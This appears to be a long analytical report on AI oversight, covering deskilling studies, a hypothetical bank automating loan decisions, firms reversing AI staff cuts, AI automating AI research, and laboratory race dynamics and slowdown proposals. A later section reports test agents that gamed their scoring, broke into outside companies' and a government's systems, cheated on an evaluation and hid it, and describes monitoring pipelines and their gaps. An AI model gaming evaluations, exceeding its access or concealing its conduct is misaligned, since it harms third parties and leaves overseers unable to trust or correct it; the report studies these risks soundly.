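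In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in charge of an agent is not enough for effective oversight. The person must also know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, control how it works and intervene in time. The builders they observed mostly offer ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, which are of little use to someone who can't tell when to intervene. If people have to review every action, the agent loses much of its value. Passi and Singh add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because their users become complacent.

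Researchers did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Its answer fell within the permitted margin, but when the scientists went through its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. The answer passed because that fly's speed happened to be close to the average. Someone who checked only the final number would have missed the error. Similarly, a loan officer who sees only a plausible income estimate cannot tell whether the agent used the applicant's accounts or a neighbouring farm's.

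Checking an agent's steps can take longer than doing the work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read. An officer who could have judged the loan alone in 20 minutes would save no time by checking a log that long. The fieldwork covers one laboratory, whose staff examine agents as their job, so it is good evidence of how errors stay hidden but not of how often they occur.

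People also hand over judgements, and some seem to like doing so. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to outsource decisions that depend on their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the worst cases, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and apparently sent them with little or no change, which a few later regretted.

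In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of these conversations seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. These were consumer chats, and the problem was concentrated in areas like relationships and health, so the rates are weak evidence about offices. Still, the ratings suggest that the bank's board could be wrong to take its officers' satisfaction with the agents as a sign that the officers are still exercising judgement.

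### Cutting the officers

The bank once employed 120 loan officers, who read 60,000 applications a year. Now that they approve nearly everything, the board reasonably asks what it is paying them for. It dismisses nobody but stops replacing those who leave. Klarna's chief executive puts Klarna's natural attrition at about 20% a year, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. At that rate, the bank's 120 officers would become 12 in about ten years.

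The bank saves 108 salaries but loses its spare capacity and the junior posts in which people learned to become senior officers. It may not notice the loss of this training until its senior officers retire. *AI Layoffs Backfire* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that IBM ran short of experienced people several years after it reduced entry-level hiring, and is now recruiting more young staff.

Next, skills and records decay. The 12 remaining officers deal with complaints, and the board sees no reason to pay them to practise on loans that the agents already handle. It also does not maintain the old scoring sheets, or the notes in which branch managers recorded why they had stopped lending on one side of the river. The agents keep far more detailed logs, but these do not include the reasons for rules that people made before the agents arrived. Eventually the bank may be unable to recognise a bad decision.

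### Polish and Norwegian endoscopists

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill through using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. The tool was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

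The effect remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they could not tell whether the doctors were searching less carefully or just more quickly.

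*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who stopped using an AI tool. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the tool, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and the before and after figures were about the same once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

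The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect could be temporary. Okumura and colleagues found that unassisted detection did not decline over three years. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal" in its title, though doctors may have improved over those years anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

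There is little evidence that doctors who keep practising permanently lose skill after using AI for a few months. But the doctors in the colonoscopy trials all went on examining patients, so the trials don't show what happens to someone who stops practising, such as a loan officer who has not assessed an application for ten years.

Studies of individuals also cannot show whether an organisation has lost an ability. A hospital whose doctors each miss more adenomas could compensate by having a second doctor watch the screen. A bank could lose the ability to assess loans even if every former loan officer remembers how, because they work elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues read single conversations, so they could not see whether a colleague stopped a bad message before it went out. They also point out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, as with people who have GPS and can no longer navigate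 by the stars. The same is true of an organisation only while it has a substitute for the AI it relies on. The bank could test this by turning off its AI agents in five of its forty branches for a week and measuring how many applications the staff decided, and how well.

### A model in which nothing recovers

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to calculate how fast whole institutions would lose the capacity to overrule AI. "Policy myopia" is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower dangers. Sahoo argues that it leads governments to delegate more and more to AI, which weakens their ability to decide for themselves. In the model, human capacity *C* changes each year as follows:

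*C*(next year) = *C*(this year) × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*)

In Sahoo's model, if all decisions are delegated to AI and people leave their own capacity unused, that capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in under four years. Sahoo finds that institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 with the lowest decay rates, and concludes that the outcome is robust because only the timing varies.

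The outcome does not vary, because the equation has no term for recovery. The bracket can never exceed 1, so capacity can stay level or fall but cannot rise, whatever rates one chooses. If the institution also rebuilt a tenth of its missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at about 37% of its original level instead of disappearing. The result depends heavily on how much institutions actually rebuild, which the equation sets at zero.

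The decay rates are also poorly supported. Sahoo borrows them from research on outsourcing, privatisation and human memory. For the 9% rate for disuse, Sahoo cites Lewandowsky and colleagues (2009) as showing that complex skills decline by 10–20% a month without practice. But the cited article, "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", doesn't support that rate. Short-term memory is what people can hold in mind for a few seconds and, going by the title, time alone doesn't erode it. *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* lists Lewandowsky's models among those that attribute such forgetting to interference from other activities rather than to time. Sahoo is also inconsistent in converting the monthly figures into annual ones, giving 8–12% in one place and 60–95% in another. A loss of 10% a month would compound to 72% a year.

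The paper's historical check is also flawed. It puts American federal spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion and also at about 86% of all federal spending, but both figures can't be right, because total federal spending was then over $2.5 trillion. Sahoo's causal account, in which disuse leads to more delegation and so to more disuse, is plausible and describes the bank quite well, but the dates the model gives for it should be disregarded.

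### Twelve officers and 60,000 applications

The bank reaches the fifth step when it wants its old process back. An update might make the agents unreliable on farm loans, or the laboratory might triple its price. The 12 remaining officers can read 6,000 applications a year, a tenth of what comes in. If each officer can train three newcomers at a time and training takes two years, the bank will have 48 officers after two years and 192 after four. It won't pass its old strength of 120 until the fourth year, even if the 12 have kept their skills and can find time to teach. If the last 12 had retired, nobody at the bank could train new officers.

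The board's reasonable choice is to pay the higher price or patch the agents, since either costs less than four years of hardly lending. The bank keeps the formal authority to cancel its contract with the laboratory, but it cannot afford to use it, so it has lost the ability to refuse. Whether an organisation in this position can recover depends on more than staffing, and a later section examines when recovery is no longer possible.

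### Does competition force the bank's hand?

The bank could have stopped after the first step, with officers who took advice and still read the files. The usual argument that it could not is about competition:

1. AI makes decisions faster or more cheaply than people.
2. Human review uses up part of that saving.
3. Some rivals drop the review.
4. Firms that keep it lose business to those that don't.

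If all four premises hold, firms will abandon human review even when their managers want to keep it. Laboratories racing to build better models face stronger pressure to do so, but the argument is also meant to apply to ordinary lenders, insurers and shops.

The first premise is safe to assume for routine work. But a decision that costs little to make can still be an expensive mistake, and firms have often saved less than they expected. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, only one AI project in four had delivered the promised return (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). AI has improved a great deal since then, so the share may well be higher now.

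The second premise is true but incomplete, because review also prevents losses. It pays for itself when

*e* × *q* × *h* > *c*

where *e* is the agents' error rate, *q* the share of errors that a reviewer catches, *h* the cost of an error to the firm and *c* the cost of a review. Say that the agents wrongly approve 2% of loans, an officer catches half of these, each costs the bank €20,000 and a review costs €50. Reviewing a loan then saves €200 on average, and a bank that cares only about profit will keep doing it. If the error rate falls to 0.4%, the saving is €40 and the bank will stop. Complacency can bring that moment forward. If the error rate only halves to 1%, but officers who have grown used to good advice now catch a fifth of the errors, the saving is also €40. A sensible bank would then review only its riskiest loans, where errors are more common, and that option weakens the argument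 considerably.

Liability raises *h*. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline argued that it was not responsible, but it had to pay the customer $880. But *h* includes only the harm that the firm itself bears. If a bank wrongly refuses a sound farm loan, it loses only a little interest, even though the farmer may lose the farm. Competition therefore gives the bank much less reason to check the loans its agents refuse than the ones they grant. Liability can also encourage firms to keep a person in the process just to take the blame for failures that person had no real means of preventing. Passi and Singh call people in that position "moral crumple zones".

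As for the third premise, rivals may well drop review, sometimes before they know whether doing so is profitable. In the IBM survey, 64% of chief executives said that fear of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. That makes the premise more likely to be true, but it also means that some of these rivals are making a mistake that their competitors need not copy. Law can make the premise false. If every bank had to have an officer read each refusal, no lender covered by the law could gain by skipping that step.

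The fourth premise is the weakest because it assumes customers will leave the careful firm and stay with the careless one. Customers who want to talk to a person may do the opposite. Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, gave about 47% of its customer enquiries to a chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, it chose not to cut around 8,500 jobs and retrained many of the staff as interior design advisers, and its design business brought in €1.3 billion in 2024. A firm can evidently automate, keep its staff and do well. But these advisers sell kitchens and do not check the chatbot, so the example counters the claim that competition forces firms to shed staff, and only partly counters the claim that it forces them to stop reviewing the AI's work.

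In lending, the fourth premise could hold for long enough to matter. A rival that dropped its review could offer cheaper loans for two years before its losses showed, and shareholders of a bank that kept its review might not wait. Customers also find it hard to tell whether a bank's officers check loans or just sign them. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. A rival whose officers sign whatever the agents recommend can advertise that a person approves every loan, and it will be faster than a bank whose officers check each one.

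The argument is therefore strong where mistakes surface late, harm people outside the firm and go unnoticed by its customers, as is broadly true of wrongly refused loans, but weak where mistakes quickly lose the firm money or customers.

### Klarna turns back, partly

Klarna took the first three steps and then reversed course. In early 2024, its case for relying on AI looked excellent. Fortune (2024) reported that its chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer service chats, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that the company expected profit to improve by $40 million that year. In May 2025, after service had deteriorated, the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

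Klarna's reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested. It began with two new freelance agents, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was still "very much" AI-first. By November 2025, CX Dive reported, the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. Klarna's workforce had shrunk from around 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000 by early 2026, and Siemiatkowski expects it to be under 2,000 by 2030. City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* reports a profit of $17 million for the first quarter of 2026. Klarna restored the option of talking to a person while continuing to automate, so it looks more like a firm choosing how to use AI than one trapped by competition.

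Klarna could reverse course mainly because people had never stopped doing the work. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna did not employ customer service agents itself and used large outside providers. At the time of the reversal, those providers still supplied "the few thousand human agents", as quoted in The Independent. The chatbot also passed difficult customers on to people, so customers still reached human agents every day. Many people can learn to answer questions about late parcels and refunds fairly quickly, and dissatisfied customers complain within days. The regional bank has none of these advantages. Its officers took years to learn the valley's businesses, and its mistakes take two years to appear.

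Other firms have reversed their cuts at greater expense. According to CNBC figures cited by IBTimes UK, around half of the companies that replaced employees with AI later rehired workers, at high cost. That is good evidence that firms can often undo staff cuts, but weaker evidence about the later steps, because most of these cuts are only a few years old and many of the people who used to do the work are still looking for jobs.

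The bank could deliberately arrange what Klarna had by luck. It could send a random 5% of applications to officers who decide without seeing the agents' decisions. That is 3,000 a year, enough work for six officers at the old pace. Their decisions would give the bank an independent measure of the agents' errors, and the officers would stay in practice and be able to train others. At €70,000 per officer, this would cost €420,000 a year, or €7 per application received. A rival that didn't do this could undercut the bank by that amount.

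## AI that builds AI: why the leading laboratories struggle to slow down

A rival that undercuts the regional bank by €7 an application wins some of its customers. A frontier laboratory that skips its checks could gain far more, because its product also helps build the next version. Claude writes code for Anthropic, and some of that code is used to train the next Claude. If the new model is better at research, its successor may arrive sooner.

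The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where people from laboratories, government, universities and civil society discussed that possibility. Participants broadly agreed that an explosion could happen, but not on how likely it was. They also thought that automating AI research could weaken human control even without one, because people would understand less about how each model was made and have less time to notice and act on problems.

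### Why review becomes the slow part

Suppose a laboratory needs 100 working days to produce a new version of its model. Coding, running experiments and analysing them take 80 days, and people spend the other 20 reviewing the work. If AI does the 80 days of work ten times faster, the total falls to 28 days. Even infinitely fast AI could not get it below 20. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get.

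As AI gets better at the rest of the work, a laboratory can save a larger share of its time by reviewing less. Review took 20% of the time before automation and now takes 71%, so halving it would now save 36% of the total, up from 10%.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes as well. Anthropic found in retrospect that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But when Claude also wrote the code, the reviewer may share the author's blind spots. People see only a small part of what the agents do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a human.

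The loop speeds up only if AI accelerates research by more than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose that each generation of model makes research *a* times as fast, while the next improvement takes *h* times as much work because researchers have already found the easy ones. The time needed for a generation then changes by a factor of *h*/*a*. If *a* is 1.5 and *h* is 1.2, each generation takes 20% less time than the last. Starting from a first generation of 12 months, five generations would take about 40 months, instead of 60 at a constant pace. If *a* is 1.2 and *h* is 1.5, each generation takes 25% longer than the last, even though AI does more of the research every year.

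Some experts at the workshop expected acceleration, while others expected a plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two camps make different assumptions about how AI research works.

### What the laboratories have measured

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

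Even a real gain in productivity would not speed up a laboratory's progress by the same factor. In March, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that its best model let them produce four times as much as they would have without AI. But their chips ran no faster, and somebody still had to choose which experiments to run. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up the staff's work fivefold would be enough. If experts disagree this much about how productivity affects overall progress, a survey of staff cannot show how fast the models are improving.

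Anthropic also estimates the share of its research that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for this measurement and that its method risks using AI to grade AI's work.

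In September, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time. The ratio measures effort, so an agent that runs for eight hours and fails counts as much as one that succeeds. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but agents may be only part of the reason, because OpenAI had much more computing power than the year before. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these figures.

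Agents are also much better at some parts of the job than others. In OpenAI's November update, they succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing code for running finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds that researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

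To measure progress more directly, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from August to October. Its main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a combined index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

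By October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Still, if a twelvefold gain in staff speed came with a doubling of progress, the ratio between the two would lie between Redwood's conversion rate and Anthropic's.

Outsiders can't properly check the 1.9 figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The second reason is a good one, but it leaves the public least informed about whatever most speeds up the research.

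Acceleration is harder to see in the public evidence. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) followed seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including the chess program Stockfish and the theory of matrix multiplication, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, but the unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

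METR's finding is the best evidence that the loop of AI building AI has begun to work, at one company and on tasks with clear answers. It doesn't show that the loop will keep getting faster.

### 2027 or 2040

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project on 10 November 2026, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

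On 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later date in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Comparing 2027 with 2040 exaggerates the disagreement, because the first date is for replacing AI researchers and the second is for automating everything, which is harder. On the most similar question, the AI Futures probabilities are roughly two to three times Erdil's, for a date a year earlier.

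The main objection to the early dates is that research also depends on computing power. Agents can design ten times as many experiments, but a laboratory with the same number of chips can run only as many as before. OpenAI accepts that computing power limits its progress and may limit it more as other bottlenecks ease. In separate questions, it asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of computing power and 40% of staff, which suggests that they find computing power somewhat harder to spare.

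Judgement may be another bottleneck. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with an AI model. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six leading models met the research group's standard for an employee when tested on its own work tasks.

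METR's assessment counts against the objection, at least for now. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by adding computing power faster than before. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has no confidence in that conclusion.

The disagreement matters less for slow institutions than it seems to. A legislature that began work today and took as long as the EU did over its AI Act would finish around the start of 2030. Erdil's forecast implies about a one in five chance that the explosion would come first.

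### What OpenAI's staff saw in May

In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first brief about the incident. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of the brief, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected the activity only in mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. Both accounts could be right, because the engineers could have noticed the traffic in May without realising that it was part of an incident.

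Most of the response lag was therefore spent on understanding what was happening. This took between six and eleven weeks, from the first sign in May, whose exact date is unclear, to the middle of July. Deciding what to do and doing it took about another week, and on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. According to Torreggiani and colleagues, METR's investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated with one another. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and the attack probably grew out of attempts to game their scoring system. This is partly why the sign was hard to read, since an engineer who saw a little of this traffic had no obvious reason to suspect anything on that scale.

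The delay mattered first to other organisations. If OpenAI had understood the traffic in May, it might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. In June, an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government Medicare portal, although it is unclear whether an earlier investigation would have stopped that.

The agents' behaviour also mattered inside OpenAI because they had cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it. A laboratory that uses evaluations to decide whether a model is safe needs to know when the scores are false. Meanwhile, staff had more and more to watch, because the agents' running time overtook the humans' working time that summer. OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by rebuilding an affected service, but the unauthorised activity resumed within days of the evaluations restarting.

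Other laboratories might have missed the same signs. Anthropic searched about 141,000 existing transcripts of its own evaluations only because OpenAI had reported a problem, and it found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

The UN panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. That conclusion is fair, but the incident is stronger evidence about OpenAI's monitoring, which the company has since expanded, than about frontier AI in general.

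### Can a laboratory slow itself?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a laboratory can slow its own work but not that of the others. A laboratory that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. They add that investors have bet on speed. According to an estimate they cite from The Information, Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The company was also preparing to list on the stock market.

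The first half of the claim is only partly true. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, on its latest models for two weeks. In August it put further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model. Over the following week, Astra-class models used 59.2% less computing power in the training and experiments OpenAI analysed. But researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so the company's research as a whole used nearly as much as before.

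The pause does show that a short stop can be manageable, since OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September. A longer stop would be riskier. At METR's current doubling time, a laboratory that stopped for three months while its rivals continued would fall behind by a factor of about 1.8.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that he did so during METR's assessment, which found Anthropic moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that wanted everyone to slow down but would not do so alone would act this way, though the behaviour may look hypocritical.

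### Alder and Birch

Suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, must each decide whether to slow down for a year. The numbers show what each outcome is worth to Alder's managers, counting profit, safety and everything else they care about. Birch's managers face the same choice with the same numbers.

| Outcome | Weak temptation | Strong temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| Alder races, Birch slows down | 3 | 5 |
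| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Alder slows down, Birch races | 0 | 0 |

When the temptation is weak, Alder does best if both slow down, but it gets nothing if it slows down alone. If *p* is the chance that Birch slows down, Alder's expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so slowing down is better once *p* exceeds two-thirds. Mutual assurance is enough for both to slow down without penalties, and inspectors could provide it by letting each laboratory see what the other is doing.

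When the temptation to race is strong, Alder races whatever Birch does, because racing gets it 5 instead of 4 if Birch slows down and 2 instead of 0 if Birch races. Birch reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, when they could each have had 4 by slowing down. Inspectors don't help in this case, because once Alder knows that Birch has slowed down, it can race and get 5.

Somebody then has to penalise racing. If a regulator catches a racing laboratory with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *F*, the expected penalty *qF* must exceed 1 before either laboratory would keep to a joint slowdown, and 2 before Alder would slow down without trusting Birch at all. A regulator that catches one violation in four would need a penalty above 4, the value of the joint slowdown, to achieve the first and above 8 to achieve the second.

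Real laboratories face this choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. If Alder cheats this year, it gains 1, but it loses 2 in every later year in which Birch races in response. Inspection alone might therefore deter cheating even when the temptation is strong, unless a year's head start decides the race, as it could if AI speeds up its own development.

Anthropic seems to describe both kinds of temptation. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other laboratories near the frontier verifiably did the same, which fits the weak kind. It also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues could inherit the lead, which fits the strong kind. Perhaps Anthropic faces the weak temptation and its rivals face the strong one. But if only Birch faces a strong temptation, it will race, and Alder will race too, although Alder would have preferred to slow down.

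The more rivals that must slow down, the harder it is to be sure that all of them will. If Alder needed five rivals to slow down and was 90% sure of each, and each decided independently, the chance that all five would do so would be 59%, which is below two-thirds.

### Proposals that offer assurance

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools could give laboratories the assurance that Alder and Birch lack, but would not force anyone to slow down.

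Laboratories have since let outside evaluators in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, says six METR staff now have access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

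Rosenbacke and colleagues object that outside evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. This matters less when the temptation is weak, because a laboratory then mainly needs to know what its rivals are doing. But the evaluators must be able to publish enough to convince those rivals, and METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic, which was separate from the new arrangement, suggests that this could be difficult. Evaluators can still correct a company's own account. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, and METR (2026) had judged in May that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

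Competitors who reassure one another about their plans can also look like a cartel. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September over their leaders' public support for slowing down. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

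The concern behind the lawsuit is reasonable, because customers can lose out when rivals agree to hold back better products. That concern applies much less to a law that orders every laboratory to slow down, since companies can obey it without making any agreement with each other.

### Proposals that need enforcement

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require laboratories to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training, as it could under the three bills before Congress. Amodei opposes a general pause, but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

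The wait would slow the feedback loop itself, and its relative effect would grow as the loop got faster. If a laboratory takes 12 months to develop each model, a 75-day wait adds about a fifth to that time. If automation cut development to two months, the same wait would more than double it. The wait would also give people time to review a model just when stopping to do so would otherwise lose a laboratory the most ground to its competitors. But a laboratory might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "much stronger", so the law would need a way to measure strength.

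On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score means better prediction.

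Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. This seems a serious problem for a binding limit based on perplexity, since a laboratory could stay within it while its agents became much better at research.

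Agreeing on a threshold would not be enough either if people could not tell when a laboratory had crossed it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking the company has already passed it. In early November, Anthropic was still preparing its own analysis.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Parts of the plan could favour large laboratories, which can more easily afford risk assessments and outside tests than small ones. But the waiting period would delay whichever laboratory had the strongest model and let the others catch up. Anthropic might still benefit from the plan as a whole, but Sacks's objection is a better reason to change the testing rules than to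 drop the waiting period.

China is the harder problem, because an American law cannot bind Chinese laboratories. If they were six months behind and did not slow down, two 90-day waits would use up the American lead. Amodei accepts that the perceived need to stay ahead limits how far democracies can slow down, and he considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rivals have checked each other before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a 1987 treaty that let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Anthropic cites the same treaty but warns that such agreements took decades to build, and that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask laboratories to start by publishing who can stop a system and how long checking takes. One company can do this alone without giving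 up any of its lead.

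## The argument that society as a whole could lose influence

A laboratory can name who is able to stop its models, but no one holds an equivalent position for a whole society. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity has no defined seat of authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. Its direction emerges from interactions among billions of people and countless institutions, so people could lose control of it even if every bank, ministry and household made individually sensible choices.

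Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out how this might happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its owner. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way through explicit influence, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through implicit influence, which they have because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
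3. If the systems relied less on human work and thought, both kinds of influence would weaken, and the results could drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI would pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
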